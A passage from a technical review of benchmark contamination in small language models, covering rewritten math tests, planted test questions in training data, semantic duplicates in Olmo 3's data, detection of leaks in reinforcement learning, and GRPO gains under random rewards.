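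Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in the ICLR Blogposts article *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, objected that a score on 100 questions is too uncertain to support these conclusions. A score of 50% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 10 points either way. They also found that the variants could be harder than the original questions. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' example template, the total number of toys ranges from 100 to 500, while the original question has 62. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) would get all three calculations right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. This 4.5-point gap is most of the 5.9 points that the model lost on GSM-Symbolic. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose score did not drop, the estimated gap was only 0.8 points.

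Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that a true reasoner who solves a question should also solve it with new names, so answers shouldn't be treated as random draws. They conceded that their results are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions. They also reported that Gemma2-9B, just above the small range, got over 98% of the calculations in its GSM-Symbolic answers right. But one model's high accuracy doesn't show that weaker models are as accurate, and even a 1% error rate per calculation lowers scores by several points on problems with several steps.

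Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-tested 20 of the open models. Their statistical model gives each template its own difficulty, so that 50 versions of one question don't count as 50 independent questions. Only eight models' scores changed significantly. The table shows the original scores, in percent, and whether the re-test found a significant change. It leaves out the Gemma models and the Llama-3-8B base model because Mirzadeh and colleagues list the same GSM-Symbolic scores for the base and chat versions, which is probably a copying error.

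| Model | 100 original questions | Variants | Significant in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | Yes |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 42.0 | 30.5 | Yes |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 48.0 | 41.1 | No |
| Mathstral-7B | 80.0 | 74.0 | Yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | Yes |
| Phi-3-mini-128k | 85.0 | 80.7 | No |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | No |

Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the variants generally contain larger numbers. When they accounted for this, the drop in scores was no longer significant for four of the eight models. They also rewrote the solved examples in the prompt in four ways, and with all four versions, five of the eight models no longer showed a significant drop. The test questions hadn't changed, so memory of their wording should have had the same effect as before. Phi-2's score still dropped when it answered in words but not when it wrote code for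 a program to run, which suggests that the cause was faulty arithmetic.

With only 100 templates, a real drop of four or five points may not be statistically significant. The re-test therefore doesn't rule out some memorization in many of these models, but it removes most of the support for a general claim that they cannot reason.

### Competition problems turned into stories

*From Abstract to Contextual* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewrites AIME problems in two ways. Scenario grounding puts a problem into a realistic story but still states every condition. For example, a 2025 problem asks how many triples of positive integers up to 3⁶ have cubes that add up to a multiple of 3⁷. In the story, the integers are the outputs of three components in an energy system, and the two powers are written as 729 and 2,187. Complexity scaling also hides some conditions in small puzzles. In this version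 of the same problem, three drones take a number of steps "below" some power of 3. Taking 250 steps is allowed and taking 2,000 is not, so the solver has to work out that the limit is 729.

The drone version also contains a mistake. The original problem allows the value 729, but the new wording, "below 729", excludes it, which changes the correct answer from 735 to 422. A model that takes the text literally would be marked wrong. Such mistakes would look like failures of the model, though they may be rare because three experts reviewed every rewritten problem.

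Cao and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 50,000 ordinary math problems with solutions generated by DeepSeek's R1. The last column below shows the factor by which training multiplied the odds of a correct answer, p/(1 − p), where p is the score as a fraction.

| Test | Before SFT | After SFT | Gain in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, original | 9.8 | 32.5 | 22.7 | 4.4 |
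| AIME 2024, scenario | 6.2 | 27.3 | 21.1 | 5.7 |
| AIME 2024, hidden conditions | 3.3 | 14.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |
| AIME 2025, original | 8.1 | 27.9 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| AIME 2025, scenario | 4.0 | 18.5 | 14.5 | 5.4 |
| AIME 2025, hidden conditions | 0.8 | 11.5 | 10.7 | 16 |

On AIME 2024, nearly the whole gain remains in the scenario version and about half remains when conditions are hidden. The smaller gain with hidden conditions could come from difficulty rather than fitting to the original test. That version is harder for the untrained model too, and the same improvement in ability adds fewer points on a test where the model solves almost nothing. Measured in odds, the gain is at least as large on the rewritten problems as on the originals, although the figure of 16 is unreliable because it starts from about four correct answers in 480 attempts. So there is no sign in these results that the training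 mainly taught the model to handle the original wording.

High scores on problems reworded as scenarios are weaker evidence against leaked answers. A scenario keeps the original numbers and answer, so a model that had memorized the problem might still recognize it. Hidden conditions make recognition harder but not impossible.

Part of the remaining gap comes from lack of practice with problems written as stories. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 20.0% on the 2024 problems with hidden conditions after training on ordinary problems, and 30.6% after further training on the same problems rewritten as stories.

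The results for reinforcement learning are less favorable. AceMath-RL-Nemotron-7B scored 20.4 points higher on AIME 2024 than R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the model it was trained from, but only 8.8 points higher on the scenario versions of the problems and 9.6 on the versions with hidden conditions. Cao and colleagues write that this training did not help on the rewritten problems, but the scores they report improved on both versions. The odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of 2.4 on the originals and by 1.4 and 1.6 on the two variants, so some of the gain may depend on the problems' familiar form. On AIME 2025 the factors were closer, at 1.7, 1.3 and 1.6. With 30 questions per exam, the difference between originals and variants could be due to chance.

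### Changed numbers and changed methods

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, changed problems from the hardest of the MATH dataset's five levels in two ways. A simple perturbation leaves the original solution method valid. A hard perturbation keeps the text similar but makes the original method give a wrong answer, so only the hard version can catch a model that repeats a memorized method. As *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) points out, however, the hard version also requires a somewhat more complex method, so even a model with no memory of the original problem should do worse.

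Cao and colleagues' fine-tuning raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 53.5% to 81.2% on the simple version and from 34.6% to 66.3% on the hard one. Repeating old methods can't explain the 31.7-point gain on the hard version, where those methods fail. The model could still have learned the methods that version requires from similar training problems, or become more reliable at using methods it already knew.

Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, are more skeptical about fine-tuning. They compared base and instruction-tuned models by pass@20, the share of problems solved in at least one of 20 attempts. Instruction tuning raised a 3B Llama 3 model from 29.0% to 67.2% on MATH-500. But tuned models scored much lower on the hard version of MATH-Perturb than on MATH-500. The 70B Llama 3, for example, dropped from 59.8% to 22.2%. MATH-500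 includes easy problems and MATH-Perturb does not, so a fair comparison would use the original versions of the MATH-Perturb problems.

They also tested the models on MedCalc, a set of over 1,000 clinical calculations, without solved examples in the prompt. The 3B Llama 3 base model solved 62.1% and the tuned version 28.9%, which seems to reverse the result on MATH-500. But in the published table, this base model and the unrelated SmolLM-3B have identical scores in six of seven categories, so at least one row is probably wrong. The tuned Qwen3-8B did better than its base model, 56.8% to 52.1%. The sampling methods also differed. The base models started each of their 20 attempts with a different likely first token, while the tuned models sampled at random, which can give less varied attempts. These figures do not show that instruction tuning harms calculation in a new field, and they give no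 evidence that it reliably helps.

*VAR-MATH* (2025) replaces the constants in AMC and AIME contest problems with variables, generates several versions of each problem with different numbers, and checks whether a model answers them consistently. Several 7B models trained with reinforcement learning scored between 36.9% and 78.6% on the original 2023 AMC problems, but between 2.0% and 57.0% on the new versions.

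Memorization of the well-known versions would explain drops this large, but stricter scoring can also produce them. Suppose a model solves any version of a problem with probability 0.369, and a problem counts only if the model solves all three versions. Its score would then be 0.369³, or 5.0%, without any memorization. The penalty is smaller for real models because some problems are much easier for them than others. To separate unreliability from memorization, researchers would have to compare the score on the original numbers with the average score on single new versions.

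### Contests scored as they are held

For MathArena, Balunovic and colleagues test models on new contests instead of rewording old problems. They run the models within hours or days of a contest's end, before developers could have trained on it. Each model gets four attempts per problem. A program compares the answers with the key, a language model checks them again, and a person looks at any disagreement. The leaderboard marks models that came out after the contest, because their developers might have used the problems.

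To check whether AIME 2024 had leaked into training data, researchers compared each model's scores on the 2024 and 2025 exams. Because one exam may be easier than the other, they used human results to adjust for difficulty. A model that matched the top 10% of contestants in 2024 would be expected to match the top 10% in 2025, even if that took a lower score. Many models did better on the 2024 exam than this method predicts, often by 10 to 20 points. QwQ-Preview-32B, which is far too large to count as a small model, did better by about 40 points.

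The adjustment assumes that problems that are harder for people are harder for models by the same amount. If the 2024 exam happened to suit language models, they would all look contaminated. HMMT provides a partial check because it is less well known, so its problems are less likely to be in training data. The same comparison between its 2024 and 2025 contests showed a much smaller gap. Leaks are therefore a good explanation for part of the AIME 2024 scores. The evidence comes mostly from larger models, and the size of the effect in a particular 7B model remains uncertain.

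### Telling memorization from a harder test

Cao and colleagues' scores include a case in which memorization of the exam is ruled out. DeepSeek released R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in January 2025, a few weeks before AIME 2025 took place. The model scored 41.5% on that exam but only 22.5% on the scenario version. It could not have trained on the original exam, so the drop of 19 points must come from the longer text, the story or faults in the rewriting. On AIME 2024, which it could have trained on, the drop was only 8.8 points. A drop on reworded problems is therefore poor evidence of memorization unless researchers test the other possible causes:

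| Other cause of a drop | Control |
|---|---|
| Harder mathematics | Give both versions to people, or to models that cannot have trained on the original |
| Harder arithmetic | Keep the numbers in the same range, or have the model write code that a program runs |
| Longer text or an unfamiliar story | Rewrite problems that are newer than the model in the same way |
| Prompt or answer format | Repeat the test with several prompts, and check answers that the program rejected |
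| Mistakes in the rewriting | Have people solve the new version without seeing the intended answer |
| Stricter scoring | Report the average over single versions as well as consistency |
| Chance | Compare versions of the same question, and count questions instead of versions |

Answer format can even hide a drop in score on new problems. Zhang and colleagues measured DeepSeek's 7B math model at 18.7% on GSM8K and 21.7% on GSM1k, but DeepSeek reported 88.2% on GSM8K. The scoring program probably rejected most of the model's correct answers because they did not follow the format of the examples, so the lack of a drop is almost no evidence that the model hadn't memorized GSM8K problems.

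Changing a test to prevent memorization from helping can also turn it into a different task. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026) kept GSM8K's stories but gave the signs +, −, × and ÷ new meanings in each problem, so remembered answers are wrong. Even after fine-tuning on worked solutions to such problems, Qwen3-4B solved only 37%. When trained to write out the steps for a program to calculate, it solved 43%. The low scores partly reflect the unfamiliar arithmetic, so we cannot tell from them how much of the model's ordinary GSM8K score came from memory.

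The most useful control for a fine-tuned model is its own base model, tested on both the original test and the changed version. A longer or harder version lowers both models' scores, so the relevant measure is whether the gain from fine-tuning shrinks. This comparison misses any leak that raised both models' scores equally, but such a leak would not explain that gain.

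## Test questions planted in training data on purpose

Changed and newly written tests give only indirect evidence of a leak, because few developers publish their training data. Some researchers therefore create the leak themselves. They train two copies of a model on the same data, except that one copy's data also includes test questions, and compare the scores. Apart from random variation between training runs, the difference is the effect of the leak.

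### How a leak grows and fades

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained models of up to 1.6B parameters from scratch. They planted questions from seven multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and common sense in the training data. Some questions appeared 4 times and others up to 144 times. The table shows the scores in percent.

| Model size | Questions not planted | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
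|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 350M | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
| 774M | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6B | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

Four copies of the test questions added about 6 points to the smallest model's score and 16 to the largest's. All four models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio called Chinchilla-optimal after the model that made it popular. The effect shrank with more clean text. In the 124M model, 12 copies added 18 points at twice the Chinchilla ratio but had no measurable effect at 15 times the ratio.

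The same fading occurred in a small model. Bordt and colleagues took a partly trained OLMo-7B, an older relative of Olmo 3, and planted four copies of the questions in its training data, which raised its scores by an average of 17 points. After they resumed normal training, 87% of the gain disappeared within the first 13% of the remaining training, leaving about 2 points. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which used models of up to 2.7B, also reports fading, but questions repeated 144 times still had a significant effect after a long stretch of clean training.

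Developers now train small models on far more tokens than the Chinchilla ratio calls for. Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens are about 42 times the Chinchilla amount for a 7B model. A few copies of a test early in pretraining would therefore probably have little effect on the base model's score, because the effect would fade over the rest of training. The effect of a leak in mid-training or fine-tuning has much less time to fade.

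A math test that requires a written solution is harder to answer from memory than a multiple-choice test, where a model only has to give the right option a higher probability than the others. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained models of 34M to 344M parameters on web text with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. With ten copies or fewer, scores stayed close to those of models trained without the test set. Scores jumped at around 100 copies, and the most contaminated models solved nearly every problem.

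The models had memorized the exact text. When the researchers reworded the questions or changed the numbers, models trained on up to 316 copies solved almost none. But models this small cannot do competition mathematics at all, so they had no skill for the leaked solutions to improve. A 4B model might learn a usable method from the same text.

Random sampling also disrupts memorized solutions, because one wrong token can lead the model away from the memorized text. If a model picks the memorized token 99% of the time, it would reproduce a 100-token solution with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, but a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for models with little contamination. Small math models are usually tested on AIME with some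 random sampling and write thousands of tokens, so they are unlikely to be reproducing whole memorized solutions, though they could still have memorized the short final answer.

### Five copies of GSM8K, followed by clean fine-tuning

Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, tested whether the effect of leaked test questions can return after it has faded. They started from the base versions of Qwen2.5 (0.5B and 1.5B) and Gemma 3 (1B and 4B), of which only Gemma 3 4B is in the small range. They trained two copies of each model on another 25 billion tokens of web text, mathematics and code. For the contaminated copy, the first 2 billion tokens included each test question from GSM8K and from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, five times. They then used either SFT or GRPO to fine-tune both copies on the official training questions for GSM8K and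 MBPP, which do not include the test questions.

The leak raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's GSM8K score sharply at first, but the contaminated copy fell back to the level of the clean one as training on clean text continued. By the end of the 25 billion tokens, the other contaminated models showed no consistent advantage either. The advantage returned after fine-tuning. On GSM8K, the contaminated copy led by more than 2 points in seven of the eight combinations of model and method, all except Qwen2.5-0.5B after SFT, and the largest lead was about 4 points.

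Kocyigit and Yildirim conclude that the later training had hidden the leaked information without erasing it. This is plausible, because a model can keep traces of a text that are too weak to change its answers, and fine-tuning on similar questions could then strengthen them. SFT on the MATH training set seems to have had the opposite effect in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, where it made models trained on more than ten planted copies worse at predicting the test solutions. But those models still had the solutions well memorized when SFT began, so SFT could overwrite that memory, whereas Kocyigit and Yildirim's models had already lost most of the advantage from the leak.

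Kocyigit and Yildirim also tested the models on GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K questions, to find out whether the leak had improved their mathematics more generally. After SFT, the contaminated copy's lead grew on GSM8K but not on GSM-Plus. After GRPO, it grew on both, though less on GSM-Plus. The code results followed the same pattern on two sets of Python problems, MBPP, which was leaked, and HumanEval, which was not.

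The difference may come from what each method rewards. SFT trains the model to imitate solutions in GSM8K's style, which could make it easier to recall leaked solutions in that style. GRPO provides no solutions to imitate, so it would strengthen what the model learned from the leak only where this helps with other questions. Kocyigit and Yildirim suggest that the planted text helped because it was high-quality and used the same prompt as the evaluation. They did not test either explanation.

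GSM-Plus is also a weak test of general skill here. Its questions are edited versions of GSM8K questions, so a model that remembers how to solve the original has an advantage on the edited one. The HumanEval result is better evidence that GRPO turned some of what the model learned from leaked questions into more general skill, because HumanEval's problems do not come from MBPP.

Kocyigit and Yildirim measure overestimation with the contamination-gap difference, d:

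d = (contaminated − clean, on GSM8K) − (contaminated − clean, on GSM-Plus)

In an invented example, the contaminated copy scores 64% on GSM8K and 42% on GSM-Plus after SFT, while the clean copy scores 61% and 41.5%. The contaminated copy leads by 3 points on GSM8K and 0.5 on GSM-Plus, so d = 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 points, and most of the GSM8K lead is specific to the leaked test. If the leads after GRPO were 3 points on GSM8K and 2 on GSM-Plus, d would be only 1. In the experiment, d was larger in the larger model of each family after SFT, and smaller or negative after GRPO. Kocyigit and Yildirim infer that larger models memorize more under SFT and generalize more under GRPO.

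The effects are too small to support that inference. For two models that score around 60% on GSM8K's 1,319 questions, the paper's formula gives a 95% margin of

1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 1,319) = 3.7 points

for the difference between them. Most of the leads are between 2 and 4 points. The formula treats the two scores as independent, which probably makes the margin too wide, since both copies answer the same questions. But it leaves out the training seed: two clean copies trained with different seeds would also differ somewhat. A trend in d based on two sizes per family could easily be chance. The return of the advantage is better supported, because it appeared in all four models, although the eight combinations come from only four pairs of pretrained models.

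The "clean" models may already have seen GSM8K questions in their original training. Qwen has not published Qwen2.5's original training data, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B can complete truncated MATH-500 questions. If the original data already contained GSM8K questions, the experiment measured only the effect of adding five more copies of them.

These results suggest that an earlier leak of test questions can make the gain from fine-tuning look a few points larger than it should, even if the fine-tuning data is clean and the base model's score is not inflated. This effect is much smaller than the 12 to 15 points that reinforcement learning added to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score in Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests. More copies of the questions, or copies later in training, could have a larger effect.

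### Equivalents of test questions in Olmo 3's training data

Kocyigit and Yildirim planted exact copies, which developers can search for. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for semantic duplicates, which can be worded differently from the test question. They could search Olmo 3's training data because it is public. They searched a 1% sample of the pretraining and mid-training data and all of the fine-tuning data for the model's instruction-following version, about 260 gigabytes of text in total.

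The researchers first used an embedding model to turn every text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had similar lists. For each test question, they picked candidates from the most similar 0.1% of the training texts. They then used a language model to classify each candidate as a duplicate or not, and a stronger model to check the positive results. Every question in MBPP had at least one duplicate, and so did 76% of the questions in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems.

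Spiesberger and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because they searched little of the pretraining data and their judge missed some duplicates. The judge also accepted some false matches. In a comparison with human labels, it accepted about 5% of the unrelated MBPP pairs, a rate that applies before the second check. Such errors can't explain the whole result, because the judge accepted about 40% of candidates in a random sample from MBPP's most similar 0.1%.

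Developers usually remove leaked questions by searching for shared word sequences. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3, for example, looked for 13 words in a row that also appear in a test question. Consider two invented problems:

- A train covers 180 km in 3 hours. How far does it travel in 5 hours at the same speed?
- In 3 hours a printer produces 180 pages. If it keeps working at this rate, how many pages will be ready after 5 hours?

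Both have the answer 300 and the same solution, but they do not share five words in a row. Searching for shorter sequences would catch more duplicates, but it would also remove harmless problems that share stock phrases such as "how many are left". Some of the duplicates in Olmo 3's data were in another language. One was a line of Python under a Chinese comment, and it matched an MBPP task about sorting a dictionary by value.

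Spiesberger and colleagues ran several published filters on the duplicates they had found:

| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 13 words in a row | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, 50 characters in a row | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| Olmo 3, full procedure | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| All tested filters together | 10.9% | 0.6% |

These percentages are low partly because the Olmo team had already filtered the data, which may have removed the duplicates that were easiest to find. But they show that this kind of filter can leave many equivalents behind. Qwen2.5-Math's developers also searched for 13-word sequences.

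### What training on the equivalents did

To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in a test, then tested it on both halves. They used MBPP and two reasoning tests, MuSR (here, murder mysteries) and ZebraLogic (logic grid puzzles). Another model generated the duplicates, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the solutions. Each test also had a related test as a control. The scores in this selection of results are percentages.

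| Test and training data | Half with duplicates in training | Other half | Related test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, no fine-tuning | 66.0 | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR, exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR, duplicates with the most changes | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic, no fine-tuning | 36.9 | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, reworded | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
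| MBPP, no fine-tuning | 46.4 | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP, duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

(The scores without fine-tuning are for the test as a whole.) On MuSR, the gain of about 20 points was the same on both halves, so the model did not simply memorize answers. But its score on TrueDetective, another set of mysteries, barely changed, a pattern Spiesberger and colleagues call shallow generalization. The other two tests fit this pattern less well. Training on reworded ZebraLogic puzzles hardly helped. Duplicates of MBPP raised the score on the related HumanEval by almost 12 points, so that improvement did carry over to another test.

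The related tests are also weak controls. Olmo 3 does little better than guessing on TrueDetective, which may be too hard to show an improvement. ZebraLogic's control, ARC-Challenge, consists of science questions, so a model could get much better at logic puzzles without improving on it.

Even on MuSR, the gain may not come from duplicates. The model trained on 125 mysteries with solutions from a much stronger model, and it could have learned from them how to solve this kind of mystery. Spiesberger and colleagues argue against this explanation because fine-tuning on the most similar non-duplicate texts in Olmo 3's data barely changed the score. But those texts were not mysteries like MuSR's. A better control would train the model on newly generated mysteries that duplicate no test question. If these helped as much, the gain would come from practice with this type of problem.

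Spiesberger and colleagues also ran a more realistic experiment on three base models: Olmo-3-7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, which is just above the small range. Each trained for ten passes over 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples. In the contaminated versions, 500 of these were duplicates or exact copies of MuSR questions, four for each question in one half of the test. The scores after the last pass were:

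| Model | Half of the test | Clean data | Duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | In training | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Other | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | In training | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Other | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | In training | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Other | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

On questions without duplicates in the training data, the contaminated models scored 10 to 11 points higher than the clean ones. The Qwen results are more convincing than Olmo's, because Olmo's two versions were level on these questions after five passes and part of the later gap came from a fall in the clean version's score, from 57.4% to 51.0%. The statistical tests compare scores question by question and, like those of Kocyigit and Yildirim, do not account for variation between training runs. However, chance is a less likely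 explanation because three models showed similar gains.

The rate of four duplicates per 10,000 training examples came from the search for MBPP duplicates, and it may be too high for other tests. MBPP's tasks are so simple that one training example can duplicate several of them. The researchers found no natural duplicates for MuSR. When they applied the MBPP rate to every question in half the test, murder mysteries made up 5% of the training data, and the model saw each one ten times.

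None of the four tests in this study is a math test, so any conclusion about GSM8K or AIME is by analogy. The analogy is reasonable because many school and contest problems share a method, and because developers often create training data by rewriting existing problems. If it holds, a small model could gain around ten points on a familiar kind of test with no test questions in its training data. The gain would extend to new questions of that kind, but might not extend to other kinds.

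### Base models that recite test questions

Exact copies of test questions also still turn up in training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) examines four recent base models, all much larger than 8B. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. A base model normally continues with more questions in the same style, but some of these models reproduced other questions from the same test set word for word, with the correct answers.

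Under the paper's rule, a leak counts only if the model writes out the complete question, any answer options or accompanying text, and the reference answer in the same item. Differences in capitalization and spacing don't matter, but a paraphrase or an equivalent answer doesn't count. The rule excludes questions that were already in the prompt. For GSM8K, the reference answer is only the final number, so the worked solution doesn't have to match.

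| Base model | GSM8K questions recited | GSM8K score | GSM8K score without recited questions | MATH-500 questions recited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.8% | 84.2 | 83.6 | 0% |
| Hy3-preview | 5.1% | 85.3 | 81.0 | 0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 4.4% | 71.7 | 68.8 | 0% |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 80.1% | 91.2 | 17.2 | 0% |

The fourth column is the paper's Anti-Hack score, which counts every recited question as wrong but still divides by the total number of questions. It is a lower bound on the model's ability because a model may be able to solve a question it has also memorized. ERNIE's 17.2% comes entirely from the 19.9% of questions it did not recite. It answered 86% of those correctly (17.2/19.9), compared with 92% of the recited ones, so the score doesn't mean that ERNIE can solve only 17% of school problems. The 86% isn't a clean estimate either, because the model may have trained on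 those questions without reciting them.

The floor is also not guaranteed, because the model still gets credit for undetected leaks. The absence of recited MATH-500 questions is only weak evidence that the models never trained on them, because a model that saw the questions one by one, in different documents, would be less likely to write them in sequence than a model that trained on the whole test file. The method can also produce false positives. WinoGrande, a test of common sense, consists of paired sentences that differ in one word, so a model can sometimes produce the second after seeing the first. The method counted 13% to 14% of it as recited for each of the four models.

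These percentages matter to anyone who fine-tunes a base model without access to its training data, because carefully filtering the fine-tuning data does not remove what the base model has already memorized. But they are not direct evidence about small models.

### Leaks in reinforcement learning data

Test questions can also enter the training data at the reinforcement learning stage. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's puzzles in the reinforcement learning data for Olmo 3's instruction-following version. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, and they attribute the rise to the leak. The Olmo team has since corrected the error. Such a leak is hard to find when the data is not public.

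The usual detectors look for text to which the model assigns an unusually high probability, as Zhang and colleagues did with GSM8K. This makes sense for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, which directly increase the probability of the training text. Reinforcement learning rewards the model's own attempts, so it doesn't necessarily make the test question or its official solution more probable.

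Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, propose a method called Self-Critique. It relies on the tendency of reinforcement learning to narrow a model's approach to problems on which it earned rewards. The model first solves the problem, then sees its own solution and has to produce a different one. For each token t in both solutions, the method calculates the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was about which token to write:

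Hₜ = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where the sum runs over the possible tokens v. The method then compares the two sequences of entropies by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for sequences with the same pattern, and multiplies the result by the ratio of the shorter length to the longer. If the similarity is 0.9 and the solutions have 400 and 500 tokens, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A high score suggests that the model could not leave its first path, and so may have trained on the problem.

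To test Self-Critique, Tao and colleagues added half of the problems from AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 to a reinforcement learning dataset. They also used two sets of logic puzzles. They report the AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random leaked problem higher than a random clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Self-Critique averaged 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.64 for DeepSeek's 7B math model, while detectors based only on the probability of the text stayed between 0.42 and 0.53. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which they tested on one set of puzzles, Self-Critique averaged 0.60.

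An AUC of 0.70 is too low to decide whether any single problem leaked, since the detector ranks three in ten pairs of one leaked and one clean problem in the wrong order. The AIME figures are also uncertain, because with 15 leaked and 15 clean problems, an AUC of 0.72 has a standard error of about 0.09.

Detection is even harder when test questions have already leaked into the pretraining data. Tao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with half of the GSM8K test set in its reinforcement learning data. Self-Critique worked much better on questions that showed little sign of having been in the pretraining data. Because GSM8K is an old public test, the method can distinguish a leak in reinforcement learning from one in pretraining on relatively few of its questions.

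## Qwen2.5-Math-7B improves when rewarded at random

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with rewards that did not depend on whether its answers were right, and its math score still rose. Such training should not work if reinforcement learning raises scores by teaching mathematics. Other teams have since tried to explain the gain, but they disagree about whether the model recalled leaked answers, relied on a useful habit it already had, or benefited from a quirk of GRPO.

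### Five rewards on the same training problems

Shao and colleagues trained the model with GRPO, using 16 attempts per problem. They varied only the rule that gave each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. They measured the gains on MATH-500, where the model scored 49.4% before this training.

| Reward | Attempts that earn a 1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Those with the right answer | 29.1 |
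| Majority vote | Those that match the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Those that match a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | Half of them, by coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Those with anything in the answer box | 13.8 |

For the incorrect reward, the researchers took the model's most common answer to each problem, kept only the problems where that answer was wrong, and rewarded attempts that repeated it. They suggest that many of these answers are close to the right one and come from largely correct reasoning, so rewarding them may still encourage good reasoning. A random reward has no such link to correct reasoning. The researchers also varied the probability of a random reward from 0.1% to 70%, and every setting eventually added 15 to 20 points. At 0.1%, only about one problem in 63 has any of its 16 attempts rewarded, so very few problems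 contribute to each update.

All these gains start from the low baseline that Chandak and colleagues criticized, so they are probably too large.

On AIME 2024, correct rewards added 15.3 points and random rewards added 10.2. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the model, correct rewards did clearly better than the other four, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, or at most little more than one question.

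In contrast, random and incorrect rewards nearly always lowered scores or left them flat in Llama and OLMo models with 3B to 8B parameters. Correct rewards still produced a significant gain in OLMo 2.

### How a coin toss can change a model

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and four are rewarded by coin toss. GRPO gives each rewarded attempt a score of +1 and each of the others −1. A correct attempt is as likely to get −1 as +1. Even if most attempts are correct, the updates don't favor correct answers, because most of the penalized attempts are correct too. Over many coin tosses, the updates should cancel out.

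The updates from random rewards may not cancel out in a single training run. Each one changes the model, and a streak of lucky rewards can strengthen a useful way of answering. Chance alone would make some runs better and others worse.

Shao and colleagues found a more systematic cause in clipping, a limit that GRPO places on how far a model can move in one round of training. The model makes a batch of attempts, and GRPO then updates it several times on that batch (eight times in their setup). For each token, GRPO tracks the ratio

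r = (current probability of the token) / (its probability when the model wrote the attempt)

With the usual limit of 0.2, a positive score stops raising a token's probability once r exceeds 1.2, and a negative score stops lowering it once r falls below 0.8. Updates in the opposite direction continue. Under random rewards, the average effect is therefore:

| Ratio r | Average effect on the token |
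|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Its probability rises |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | None |
| Above 1.2 | Its probability falls |

Clipping works against unlikely tokens. A token with a probability of 2% is pulled back down as soon as it passes 2.4%. A token at 85% would have to pass 102%, which is impossible, so clipping never pulls it down. Over many updates, the model writes more of what it already tended to write. Its score improves only if its usual way of answering works better than the alternatives.

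Consistent with this explanation, the average probability of the model's tokens rose with clipping on and stayed about constant with it off. Without clipping, random rewards brought no gain on average. However, two of the team's three methods of removing clipping also cut the number of updates by a factor of eight. The third method kept the number of updates the same, and some of its runs reached high scores.

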